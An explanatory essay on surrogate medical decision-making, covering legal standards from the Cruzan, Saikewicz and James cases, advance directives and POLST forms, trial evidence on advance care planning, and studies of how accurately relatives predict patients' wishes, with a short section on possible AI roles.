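# Representing the preferences of people who cannot speak for themselves

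## Who decides for someone who cannot, and by what standard?

Surrogate decision-making is the practice of choosing on behalf of someone who cannot make a choice or cannot communicate it. Hospitals meet it when a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia. Lawyers, trustees and executors meet it when a client has lost their faculties, has died or is out of reach. The represented person is the one whose wishes are at issue, and a proxy is anyone who decides or speaks for them: a relative, an appointed agent, a guardian or an institution. (Medicine also uses the word "surrogate" for the proxy.)

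The American case of Nancy Cruzan involves most of the difficulties. On 11 January 1983, she lost control of her car in Missouri. Paramedics restarted her heart and breathing, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes, and she never regained awareness. Surgeons put in a feeding tube with the consent of her then husband. When it became clear that she would not recover, her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding, but the staff refused without a court order. Cruzan had left no written instructions, but her parents cited a conversation about a year before the crash in which she told a housemate that, if sick or injured, she would not want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. The trial judge found this sufficient. Missouri's highest court called the remark unreliable and reversed his ruling, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that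 decision 5–4 in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990).

The parties in the case agreed that Cruzan could not decide for herself, but they disputed who could decide for her, what standard that person should apply, and how much proof was needed.

Such cases are hard partly because the represented person may never be able to object. Someone in a passing delirium will recover and can undo some of what a proxy did, while someone with advanced dementia will not. People who are missing, detained or at sea usually come back and can then hold their representative to account, which the dead can never do. Where recovery is possible, waiting is often the best protection. English law requires a decision-maker to consider whether the person is likely to regain the ability to decide. The government's Explanatory Notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) explain that the decision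 might be able to wait until then.

### Capacity and the kinds of proxy

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A woman with moderate dementia may be able to say which of her children should look after her but unable to weigh the risks of heart surgery. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, a model statute for American states, therefore treats capacity as something a person can have for one decision and lack for another. Under English law, an unwise decision does not by itself show that the person was unable to make it, a point Lady Hale repeated in the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013).

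The model statute recognises three kinds of proxy. An agent is someone the represented person appointed, while capable, in a power of attorney for health care. A default surrogate gets authority from a statutory list when there is no agent or guardian available. Under the Utah Code's *Default surrogate* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, such a person may act only in that gap. The Utah list, as the legal-research site Counsel Stack reproduces it, begins with any adult the patient has identified for the job outside a formal power of attorney, and goes on to the spouse, with exceptions. A guardian gets authority from a court. (A guardian *ad litem*, who will come up again, is different: a court appoints one to represent a person within a single lawsuit.)

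In England, decisions can be made by an attorney whom the person appointed earlier or by a deputy whom the court appoints. An attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing them expressly grants that power, and a deputy cannot refuse it at all. Relatives who hold neither role cannot make the decision, but the decision-maker should consult them.

### Three standards, one patient

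Medical ethics usually ranks three standards for a proxy's decisions. The first is the person's expressed wishes. If the person gave an instruction that covers the situation, either aloud or in an advance directive (a document prepared in case of later incapacity), the proxy should make sure it is followed. Without such an instruction, the proxy should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the person would have decided, given everything known about their values. If too little is known for that, the proxy uses the best interests standard and chooses what is best for the person.

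Moving down this order changes the proxy's job. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (Braun, Naik and McCullough, 2009) draws on a qualitative study of relatives who had acted as proxies for seriously ill patients. Those who felt sure of the patient's wishes saw themselves as reporting those wishes rather than making a decision. The paper gives the example of Mr H, who had a progressive nerve disease and said many times over seven years that he never wanted to be on a ventilator. When he became delirious, his wife passed this on. Mrs F, by contrast, had lung cancer and had never discussed medical care with her husband. Ten days after doctors put her on a ventilator, he had to choose between a tracheostomy and comfort care, and he asked them to do everything while he came to terms with her death. The distinction between reporting and deciding is useful, but it depends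 on how certain the proxy feels, and a proxy who feels certain may still be wrong about the patient's wishes.

The outcome of Cruzan's case depends on which standard one applies. If only an express instruction counts, the feeding continues, because her remarks to the housemate never mentioned feeding tubes or the withdrawal of treatment. Under substituted judgment, the feeding stops, because her family could argue from her character that she would have wanted this. Her sister told a reporter that their belief about her wishes came largely "from who she was before the accident", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Comatose Woman Dies 12 Days After Life Support Is Halted* (1990). The best-interests standard does not settle the case. Her guardian ad litem thought that stopping was best for her, while her physician, James Davis, believed for years that the feeding should continue. Davis changed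 his mind after someone asked him to imagine himself in her state, which he testified would be "a living hell". His testimony is evidence of what he would want, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence about Cruzan.

### Someone who never had capacity

A proxy using substituted judgment reasons from what the person said, valued and did while capable of deciding, but some people have never had that capacity. Joseph Saikewicz, the subject of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), was 67, had lived in state institutions since 1923 and had a mental age of under three. He could not speak and made his wishes known by gestures and grunts. In April 1976 doctors found that he had an acute and invariably fatal leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, probably for 2 to 13 months, and would certainly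 cause him immediate suffering. Without it he would probably die within weeks or months and in little pain. His two sisters, the only relatives anyone could find, preferred not to be involved. The probate judge ordered that he not receive chemotherapy, and the higher court agreed.

The court justified leaving Saikewicz's leukaemia untreated by substituted judgment. It held that the right decision was the one he would make if he were competent, but taking into account his present and future incompetence. It is hard to say what this describes, because a competent Saikewicz would have been a different man with a different life, and nobody had any evidence of what that man wanted. His case was distinctive because he would feel pain and fear without knowing why, and staff might have to restrain him for the slow infusions. These are strong reasons, but they concern what the treatment would be like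 for him, which is a matter of best interests. The guardian ad litem had initially advised that leaving the leukaemia untreated would be in Saikewicz's best interests.

The court based its reasoning on equality. Competent patients may refuse a harsh treatment with poor prospects, so forcing it on every patient who lacks capacity would treat those patients as worth less. This argument shows that refusal had to be an option for Saikewicz, but not that he would have chosen it.

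The court's reasoning about statistics is more convincing. Witnesses agreed that most people with this leukaemia choose chemotherapy, but the judges held that this was not direct evidence of what Saikewicz would have chosen, because those people know why they are in pain and what they hope to gain. A fair comparison would be with what people would choose if they were told only that something painful and unfamiliar was about to happen to them, in a strange place and possibly under restraint, for a benefit they could not understand. The court contrasted his case with that of Karen Quinlan, who fell into a vegetative state in 1975 at the age of 21. Anyone with her injury would be in the same condition, so what most people would want in that condition was some evidence of what she would want. Her father could also draw on years of closeness to her.

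Courts applied substituted judgment to property before they applied it to medicine. In 1816 an English court used it to authorise a gift from an incapacitated person's estate to someone that person had no duty to support. In 1969 a Kentucky court used it to let surgeons take a kidney from an incapacitated donor, reasoning that donor and recipient would both benefit. In each case someone else stood to gain from a finding about what the represented person would have wanted, which is a good reason to ask how a proxy reached that finding.

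### What the law asks for

Missouri addressed that worry by allowing a proxy to end life-sustaining treatment only with "clear and convincing" evidence that the patient wanted this. That standard is higher than the balance of probabilities used in most civil suits, but lower than the proof needed for a criminal conviction. New York's highest court had explained it as proof of "a firm and settled commitment".

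The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows a state to require this much proof. The majority assumed that a competent person has a right to refuse even food and water delivered by tube. But a person without capacity can exercise such a right only through a surrogate, and a state may check that the surrogate is following the patient's wishes. Some families will not protect the patient, and when everyone at a hearing wants the same result, there is no real opponent to test the evidence. A high standard of proof also puts the risk of error on those who want to stop treatment. The majority thought this fair because a patient wrongly kept alive might still benefit from new medicine or new evidence, whereas a wrongful withdrawal of treatment is "not susceptible of correction". They admitted that the rule might have defeated Cruzan's real wishes, and compared it to the requirement that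 wills be in writing, which sometimes defeats the wishes of the dead.

The argument about correction gives too little weight to the harm of continuing unwanted treatment. If Cruzan did not want to live on the tube, nobody could give her back the years she spent on it. Still, continued feeding kept the question open long enough for new evidence to arrive. Three friends testified that she had said she would never want to live "like a vegetable" on medical machines, as UPI (1990) reported. On 14 December 1990 the trial judge found the evidence clear and convincing. The feeding stopped, and she died 12 days after the ruling. Her condition had not changed since June, and presumably neither had the wishes she had once held, but the court now had more witnesses to them.

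The standard in English law is the person's best interests, and their wishes are part of that test. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings (especially any relevant statement written while they had capacity), their beliefs and values, and any other factors they would be likely to consider if they were able. The decision-maker must also involve the person as far as possible and, where practicable, consult carers and others interested in their welfare. According to the Explanatory Notes, the test is objective and no factor has priority over another. This leaves considerable room for judgment, as the case of David James showed.

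James, a professional musician in his late sixties, was put on a ventilator in 2012 after catching an infection in hospital. Months later he still depended on it, and he had also had a stroke and a cardiac arrest. He lacked capacity, but he recognised his family and enjoyed their visits. His hospital asked for a declaration that it could withhold three invasive treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. The trial judge refused, holding that "recovery" meant a return to a life that James himself would find worthwhile. The Court of Appeal allowed the withholding, but its judges reasoned differently. Sir Alan Ward looked mainly to James's medical interests and judged the treatments futile. Lady Justice Arden started from his wishes but held that, where these were in doubt, the court should assume he would act as a reasonable person would, and that a reasonable person would decline.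 The UK Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge on the law. Lady Hale wrote that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view", which makes the views of a reasonable patient irrelevant. But the different tests explain only part of the difference in result. James had deteriorated sharply in the fifteen days between the hearings, and for that reason Lady Hale thought the appeal judges were right to allow the withholding.

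Read this way, best interests comes close to substituted judgment, although other considerations can still outweigh the person's wishes. A court deciding for a patient has no more power than the patient would have had, so it cannot order doctors to give a treatment they think inappropriate. How a family can challenge such a clinical judgment is now in dispute. In February 2026 a hospital declined to continue dialysis for a Mr Barnor, who had severe brain damage after a series of strokes and whose family believed he was improving. He died on the morning of the day a court was to consider his best interests. The Court of Appeal had already held that all decisions about adults without capacity, including clinical ones, must be in their best interests, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* reports. On 12 and 13 January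 2027 the UK Supreme Court is due to hear *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026), which concerns whether health service bodies must themselves take such disputes to court.

The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes a more radical position. It reads Article 12, on equal recognition before the law, as ruling out best interests for adults altogether. Where serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, the Committee's *General comment No. 1* (2014) requires a "best interpretation of will and preferences". The Committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and act on them. It holds that weak skills call for support, such as help with communication or a trusted helper, and never justify removing legal capacity. It rejects even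 the usual test of whether someone can understand and weigh information, arguing that assessors apply it in a discriminatory way and cannot see into another mind. The Committee wants guardianship abolished and was still telling governments so in 2025, as a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) records. Its objection largely does not apply to an agent whom the person chose and who follows that person's wishes, because the Committee is objecting to decision-makers whom others can impose and who go by an objective view of the person's good.

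For Cruzan after 1983, a best interpretation could draw only on her past, much as substituted judgment does. For Saikewicz, it has an advantage over substituted judgment because a man who communicates by gesture still shows fear, comfort and attachment, and a proxy can interpret those without inventing a competent version of him. Two sincere proxies may still interpret them differently.

### Where an AI could come in

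One way an AI could help in this process is by looking for evidence. The court decided Cruzan's case on three friends' memories of remarks she had made. A system with access to someone's messages, letters and medical notes might find similar remarks, which a family or a judge could read and assess for themselves.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) proposed a program that uses the preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. In its example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. The doctor enters his characteristics and circumstances, and the program returns the likelihood that he would want antibiotics. The estimate might inform the family's decision. It might also replace that decision when nobody knows the patient's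 wishes, or when the patient had asked for this in an advance directive. The Saikewicz judges' question applies to any such program, because the estimate depends on whether the people in the data resemble the patient in the respects that matter.

The third role is to act for the person, as an advocate or an agent. Cruzan's guardian ad litem shows how demanding advocacy can be. He agreed with her parents that the feeding should stop, but he still appealed against the ruling in their favour because he thought he owed it to her to have the state's highest court settle a new question. An AI cannot be an agent under the Uniform Law Commission's definitions, which require an agent to be an adult or emancipated minor. But a guardian can be a company, a public agency or another legal entity, so an organisation that runs an AI might conceivably serve as one where guardianship law permits.

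In all three roles, the AI's user is often someone other than the person being represented. A daughter types the question, a guardian uploads the letters, or a hospital pays for the software, and any of them may benefit from the answer. Cruzan could not have read what a system wrote about her or told anyone it was wrong.

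## What can written instructions settle?

Nancy Cruzan left nothing in writing, so a judge had to work out her wishes from what friends remembered her saying. An advance directive is meant to prevent this. It can settle a decision if its writer foresaw and understood the illness and the treatment, and left the document where a doctor would find it. Often at least one of these conditions is not met, and programmes that encourage people to plan ahead have had disappointing results in trials.

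### From signature to bedside

An advance directive can contain a living will, a proxy appointment (a power of attorney that names an agent) or both. A living will gives instructions about treatment, for example that doctors should not use a feeding tube if the writer is permanently unconscious.

Under the American model statute, an instruction can take any form, even oral, while a proxy appointment needs a signature and an adult witness other than the proxy. But giving an instruction requires more mental capacity. The person must understand the main risks and benefits of the choices in it, whereas appointing a proxy takes only a rough grasp of who the proxy is and what the role involves. Someone who can no longer give an instruction may therefore still be able to appoint a proxy.

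Under either document, a person who has capacity still makes their own decisions. The model statute presumes capacity until a court, or a qualified professional who has examined the person, finds otherwise, and it bars relatives and the proxy from making that finding. A living will often has a second requirement, such as terminal illness, before it takes effect. A doctor who has found the document must judge whether the patient is in the condition it describes and whether the instruction covers the proposed treatment.

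Ambulance crews attempt resuscitation unless there is a medical order against it, and they cannot act on an advance directive. The POLST form (the letters originally stood for Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment) is a medical order they can follow, intended for people who are already seriously ill or frail. A health professional completes it after talking with the patient. According to National POLST's *Who is a POLST form for?*, it covers resuscitation, transfer to hospital, intensive care and feeding tubes, and families often keep it on the refrigerator, where crews know to look. The form can also order full treatment, as in the organisation's example of a 75-year-old man with early dementia but otherwise good health who wants doctors to make every effort.

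According to a comparison chart in the Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Advance Care Planning*, a POLST form cannot appoint a proxy, but in most states a proxy can complete, change or cancel the form. A proxy cannot do this with an advance directive. A POLST form dated after the person lost capacity may therefore record what the proxy believed the person wanted.

### Where the process breaks down

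In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021), the palliative medicine specialists Morrison, Meier and Arnold list eight things that must go right for advance care planning to work. Patients must be able to say what they value and which treatments would fit those values in situations they can only imagine. Clinicians must draw this out, and someone must record it. When the patient loses capacity, the document or proxy must be available and the patient's preferences must not have changed. The proxy must decide as the patient would have. Clinicians must read the document and discuss it with the proxy, they must follow the patient's wishes, and the health system must pay for the care those wishes call for. Some steps succeed much less than 95 per cent of the time, but even if every step succeeded that often, independently of the others, all eight would succeed in only about two-thirds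 of cases.

Most people never write instructions. In 2015, two years after Switzerland introduced advance directives, 79 per cent of its residents aged 55 and over had heard of them but only 24 per cent had completed one, according to *Awareness, approval and completion of advance directives in older adults in Switzerland*. *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status* examined emergency patients with a raised risk of dying and found that most of them also had no proxy, living will, directive or POLST form in the hospital's electronic record. Some may have had paper copies that the researchers could not see, but the doctors treating them might not have seen those either.

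Paper copies of advance directives tend to stay in safes and drawers when the patient leaves in an ambulance, according to the Advisory Board's *Why advance directives get ignored* (2014). The people most likely to need a directive also tend to have several specialists, some of whom never received a copy. Oregon set up an electronic registry of POLST forms in 2009 to deal with this problem.

A document that reaches the bedside may still be too vague to apply. "No heroic measures if I am dying" leaves a doctor to decide whether antibiotics are heroic and whether a patient with a one-in-three chance of leaving hospital is dying. One remedy is to define the conditions in law. Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) explain in *PreCare*, a study of an AI planning tool, that Taiwan's statute lists terminal illness, irreversible coma, permanent vegetative state, severe dementia and other diseases the government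 designates. This makes it clearer when an instruction applies, but an instruction tied to the list gives no direct guidance about someone with moderate dementia who breaks a hip.

Precise instructions can also fail when something happens that the writer never considered. Suppose a man with chronic lung disease writes that he never wants to be on a ventilator, because he fears spending his last months on one. He then has a severe allergic reaction and needs a ventilator for two days. His instruction rules it out, but his reason for writing it does not apply, so a proxy might fairly treat the instruction as evidence of what he wanted to avoid. Working this out requires a conversation with the patient or proxy, which a written directive can discourage. Morrison and colleagues report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, overwhelmed hospitals made treatment decisions from written directives instead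 of talking to patients or their proxies.

The writer may also have been mistaken about the treatment. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, analysed a national survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. Respondents chose one of four probability bands for a 70-year-old's chance of surviving until discharge after cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) outside a hospital. The true figure in Switzerland is below 8 per cent. Only 9.3 per cent of respondents chose the right band, 0 to 25 per cent, while 65.2 per cent said they would want CPR themselves. After adjustment for age, health, education and other characteristics, those who chose the right band were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR.

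A survey of this kind cannot show that the false belief produced the preference, since people who want to be revived may also be inclined to think it works. In earlier experiments, though, most participants declined CPR once someone had explained the odds, which makes a causal link more plausible. The survey question may have inflated the wish for CPR because it offered no alternative such as comfort care. It also asked about a 70-year-old outside hospital, and a healthy 58-year-old might reasonably expect better odds. The University of Basel's *Resuscitation after a cardiac arrest the chances for survival are overestimated* reports a separate survey in which 80 per cent of respondents wanted resuscitation and, on average, put the chance of surviving without brain damage at 40 to 60 per cent. Writing for the Swiss Resuscitation Council in *Unrealistic expectations or hopeless actions*, Suppan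 and Burkart (2023) similarly objected that this survey's only clinical example was too pessimistic.

Mistakes about other treatments are common too. Older adults in the Swiss national survey overrated fourth-line chemotherapy, tube feeding for people who are dying, and hospital admission for pneumonia in advanced dementia, and they underrated pain relief at the end of life, according to *Perceptions and Knowledge Regarding Medical Situations at the End of Life*. A person can therefore tick a box sincerely, with full capacity and proper witnesses, and still have misunderstood the question.

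### Does planning get people the care they want?

Advance care planning is the wider process around the document, in which people think about what they value, discuss it with relatives and clinicians, choose a proxy and record the result. It aims for goal-concordant care, meaning care that matches what the patient wanted, after the patient can no longer ask for it.

Morrison and colleagues argue that advance care planning does not achieve its aim of matching care to patients' goals. They cite a 2018 overview of 80 systematic reviews, which found no evidence that planning influenced decisions near the end of life or made such a match more likely, and a 2020 review of 62 recent high-quality articles, which found no link between planning and care that matched patients' goals. Five large randomised trials followed, the largest with 12,479 residents of 360 nursing homes. None found a meaningful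 difference in patients' use of health care, their quality of life or the match between their care and their goals.

Defenders of planning reply that it is necessary for good care but not sufficient. The reply has some merit, since seven sound steps are wasted if the eighth fails. But the claim is hard to test, because a defender can blame any bad result on a later step. Morrison and colleagues answer that planning takes money and attention from other work, and that patients leave planning sessions with serious misconceptions about life-sustaining treatment. They would rather people appointed a trusted proxy early and researchers worked on improving the conversation between proxy and clinician when a real decision arises.

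Three newer trials test parts of this argument. *Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care* (2025) reports the largest, SHARING Choices, which randomised 51 primary care practices in two American health systems to offer the programme or usual care. The programme practices had 22,949 patients aged 65 or over, and the usual-care practices had 41,966. The programme included a letter from the clinic, a blank directive by post, printed guidance, a checklist for patient and family, and access to a trained facilitator. Among patients with nothing on file at the start, 12.0 per cent of those in programme practices had recorded preferences a year later, compared with 6.6 per cent under usual care.

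The second main result was unfavourable to the programme. Among 1,498 seriously ill Maryland residents who died, 28.8 per cent of those from programme practices received potentially burdensome care in their last six months, compared with 20.9 per cent of the others. This might mean that the programme did harm, but the measure counts treatments whether or not the patient wanted them, and someone who writes "do everything" has also stated a preference. Facilitators tried nearly 18,000 times to contact patients, but only 1,181 patients, about 5 per cent of the programme group, had a conversation with one, so the trial is better evidence about posting forms to large numbers of people than about careful discussion.

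More personal contact produces more documents. *Interventions to Improve Advance Care Planning Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (2025) reports a trial in 50 University of California clinics with 5,810 seriously ill patients who had neither a directive nor a POLST form on record. One group received a letter and a blank directive, another also received a pamphlet and a link to a planning website, and a third received all of this plus outreach from a health navigator. After two years, 13.7 per cent of the first group, 12.7 per cent of the second and 19.8 per cent of the third had a document on file. Even with a navigator, about four in five patients still had none. Use of health care did not differ between the groups. The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show what the letter alone achieved.

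The most encouraging result comes from *Effect of Emergency Department-Initiated Video-Enhanced Advance Care Planning on Documentation* (Volandes, Bohossian and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial of 598 patients in three emergency departments. The patients were 65 or older, or 50 to 64 with a serious illness. Half received usual care. The others watched a five-minute video and had a structured conversation with a trained clinician, and their own doctors received a summary. Three months later, 45.6 per cent of the intervention group had advance care planning on record, against 31.3 per cent of the controls. Among the 94 patients who died, the median score for goal concordance was 10 out of 10 in the intervention group and 7 in the control group.

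The difference is large, and the assessors did not know which group a patient had been in, but it rests on 94 deaths and a secondary outcome. Mass General Brigham's *Emergency Department Intervention Boosts Advance Care Planning and Goal-Aligned, End-of-Life Care* explains that clinicians scored how well care matched patients' documented wishes. The intervention also produced more documentation, so part of the gap could come from clearer records rather than better-matched care. Two of the authors, Volandes and Davis, lead a nonprofit that supports the use of video decision aids. A larger trial that interviewed bereaved relatives in both groups would be more persuasive.

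Directives look better in a 2026 cohort study by Scerpella, Roth, Giovannetti and others in the *Journal of the American Geriatrics Society*. They examined 2,850 people aged 65 or over who died during a trial of advance care planning, apparently SHARING Choices, in 51 practices around Maryland and Washington. Only 553 of them (19.4 per cent) had a directive in their electronic record six months before death. Of these, 19.9 per cent received potentially burdensome care, compared with 26.8 per cent of the rest, and 23.2 per cent died in hospital, compared with 32.1 per cent. The differences remained after adjustment for illness, demographics and earlier use of health care.

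Medical Futility Blog's *Advance Directives Work* (2026) concluded from this that people with an available directive benefit by getting care that fits their values. The cohort does not establish that, because it measured how much treatment people received and where they died without comparing either with their wishes. The study also did not assign directives at random, so people who wrote one may already have wanted less treatment and told their families so. They would then have died with fewer interventions whether or not anyone read the directive. This could also explain why the trial and the cohort had opposite results in what seem to be the same practices, since the trial compared whole groups of patients and the cohort compared patients who had made a directive with those who had not.

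Scerpella and colleagues found no significant association among patients with dementia. This is discouraging because people with dementia can depend for years on what they said earlier. But it doesn't prove that directives fail them, since a real effect is easy to miss in a smaller subgroup.

### Do people keep the same preferences?

Even a well-informed instruction records what someone wanted on a particular day, and they may later want something else. A 2014 systematic review by Auriemma and colleagues supported the view that preferences about end-of-life care are mostly stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, object that the earlier reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. They gathered 25 later studies covering 5,711 seriously ill patients. In ten of these studies,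 at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

The definition of change accounts for some of this. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single different answer at any point, so the proportion counted as unstable can only rise as interviewers ask more often. Suppose patients' real preferences never change, but each patient has a one-in-ten chance of giving a stray answer at each follow-up. After one follow-up, 10 per cent would count as unstable. After six, the most in any of the 25 studies, about 47 per cent would (1 − 0.9⁶). In the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment. However, some studies classed people who had dropped out as stable, which tends to lower the share counted as unstable.

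Random answers probably don't explain all the changes in patients' preferences, because some changes were linked to patients' experiences or state of mind. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless shifted towards preferring quality of life over length of life. In three studies, patients who misunderstood their prognosis changed their preferences more often, and in one of these they shifted towards more aggressive treatment. Planning sessions between the interviews made no clear difference.

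Broad aims may last longer than choices about particular treatments, but the evidence is mixed. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail people with a median age of 84 for six months after an acute illness and asked them to rate six aims. Most participants consistently rated five of the aims as important, including comfort, independence and staying out of hospital. Fewer than half consistently rated extending life as important. But people can easily keep rating comfort and independence as important when they don't have to choose between them, and Murali and colleagues found that overall goals changed about as often as preferences for specific treatments.

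The date and history of an instruction therefore matter as well as its wording. Mr H's repeated refusals of a ventilator during his illness were much stronger evidence than a single form completed in good health ten years earlier would have been. The model statute lets a person's latest instruction override earlier ones, but this helps only if somebody asks again. Health professionals are responsible for reviewing a POLST form when the patient moves to a new facility, when their condition changes substantially or when their goals change. With an advance directive, review is up to the individual. Research has not established how often people should revisit their plans or which parts most need it, according to a summary by Hospice Palliative Care Ontario, *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*. (A person who has lost capacity may also seem to want the opposite of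 what they wrote, which raises a different problem, in psychiatric directives as well as in dementia.)

### Help with saying it in the first place

Several of these failures begin before anyone signs the instructions, because the person has not thought about what matters to them, does not know what the treatments do, or has not considered the consequences. An AI system can help with all three while the person can still correct it. PreCare, a planning website that Hsu and colleagues built in Taiwan on OpenAI's GPT-4o, is an early attempt to do this.

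The team observed five group consultations with 18 patients at a Taiwanese hospital, then watched 14 people use a conventional planning website. The website users complained that nothing they typed had any effect. One pointed out that he could write that he valued quality of life over length of life, then choose aggressive resuscitation, and get no warning that the two conflicted.

PreCare has three assistants. The first interviews the user about their values, one question at a time, and asks for more when an answer lacks detail. The second answers medical questions from a database that physicians checked, and shows common questions for people who do not know what to ask. Before the user decides, the third goes through the consequences of each option, including side effects, cost, the burden on carers and the long-term outlook.

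Twelve people aged 26 to 73 then tried the site with and without the assistants, in varying order. Eleven preferred having them. With the assistants, users typed about 358 words on average, compared with 88 without, and reported knowing more and feeling more confident in their decisions. One participant said they had learned only from the question-and-answer tool that CPR fails more often than it succeeds. They refused every treatment after using the tool, but would probably have accepted them all otherwise.

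This user illustrates the Swiss researchers' point about false beliefs. But a swing from everything to nothing after one session also shows how much people's choices depend on what an assistant tells them and how it words it. The designers had physicians and social workers check the information to keep it balanced, but did not test whether the new choices would last a month or lead to better-matched care. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of success. One participant felt less confident with the assistants because using them revealed how little the participant had understood, and that lower confidence may have been more accurate. Another felt hurried into replying and reflected better alone.

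A social worker in the study described a patient who said nothing during a consultation and chose to receive all treatments. The family was shocked and kept asking questions afterwards. They concluded that the patient really wanted to die with dignity, and the patient signed a new document. The questions may have uncovered a wish that the consultation missed, or a quiet patient may have given in to relatives. A doctor could not tell which from the second form alone. PreCare also produces a summary of the conversation, and some users thought this would help doctors and relatives understand the reasons for their choices. If the person has read the summary and agreed with it, a proxy could use those reasons when the instruction does not fit what has happened.

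## How well do relatives know what the person wants?

When no written instruction fits the case, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. In experiments, relatives who sincerely try to answer are wrong about a third of the time. Self-interest does not explain these errors, because the relatives gain nothing from a wrong answer in an experiment.

### Testing a proxy

Because nobody can check a proxy's answer against the wishes of an unconscious patient, researchers recruit pairs of people who can both make their own medical decisions. One, acting as the patient, says which treatments they would want in various illnesses, and the other, questioned separately, predicts those answers. In a typical scenario, which Shalowitz and colleagues quote in a 2007 paper, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake. The question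 is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that compared proxies' predictions of what patients would want with the patients' own answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, and produced 19,526 predictions. Proxies were right 68 per cent of the time. Proxies chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better than those who had not. In several studies, doctors did worse than relatives.

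In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) recruited 64 families in Switzerland, picked one member of each at random to play the patient, and had the others predict that person's answers to 24 scenarios, first alone and then together. The proxy the patient would have chosen was right 68 per cent of the time, and the one Swiss law would have assigned was right 70 per cent of the time. Families reached 71 per cent by discussion and 72 per cent by majority vote. A family member picked at random scored 67 per cent, so accuracy hardly depended on who made the prediction.

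The finding that talking beforehand makes no difference is surprising, and other evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) tabulated studies that included a scenario of dementia or other cognitive impairment. Median agreement was 71 per cent, and results ranged from 33 to 100 per cent. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had talked to the proxy in detail about end-of-life care. A proxy who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time would then be right about 74 per cent of the time. But two later analyses, each of 2,750 pairs, found no such gain.

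Perhaps the content of the conversation matters. A proxy can learn little about whether someone would want dialysis from a remark about not wanting to be a burden. A proxy can also know the person well but misunderstand the illness. In one experiment, every proxy who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted the person's wishes correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The experiment involved just 14 pairs, so this is weak evidence.

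### What agreement hides

An accuracy figure such as 68 per cent means little unless we also know how many of the patients wanted the treatment. If 90 per cent of patients want a treatment, a proxy who always says yes will be right 90 per cent of the time, even if they know nothing about the individual patient.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom had come in with a stroke, and the companion each patient named as a proxy. Everyone answered four questions about a hypothetical stroke. The first offered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and the second between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot. The last two offered a choice between the drug and a place in a clinical trial. One trial split patients evenly between treatments, and the other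 assigned more patients to whichever treatment was doing better. Patients and proxies agreed 76.5 per cent of the time.

Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for chance. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement to expect if patients and proxies answered independently but each group gave the same overall proportion of yes and no answers, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the first question, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the proxies said yes. With this many yes answers in each group, 95.1 per cent of pairs would agree by chance (0.975² + 0.025²). The actual figure was 96 per cent, which gives a kappa of only 0.18.

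| Choice | Agreement | Kappa | Score for always giving the commonest answer | Patients with the less common wish whom proxies identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Drug or clot removal | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Drug or ordinary trial | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |
| Drug or adaptive trial | 49% | −0.02 | 58% | 41 of 84 |

On all four questions, a proxy who gave the commonest answer every time would have beaten the real proxies. (Such a proxy would have to know what most patients want, which is the information that statistical predictors supply.)

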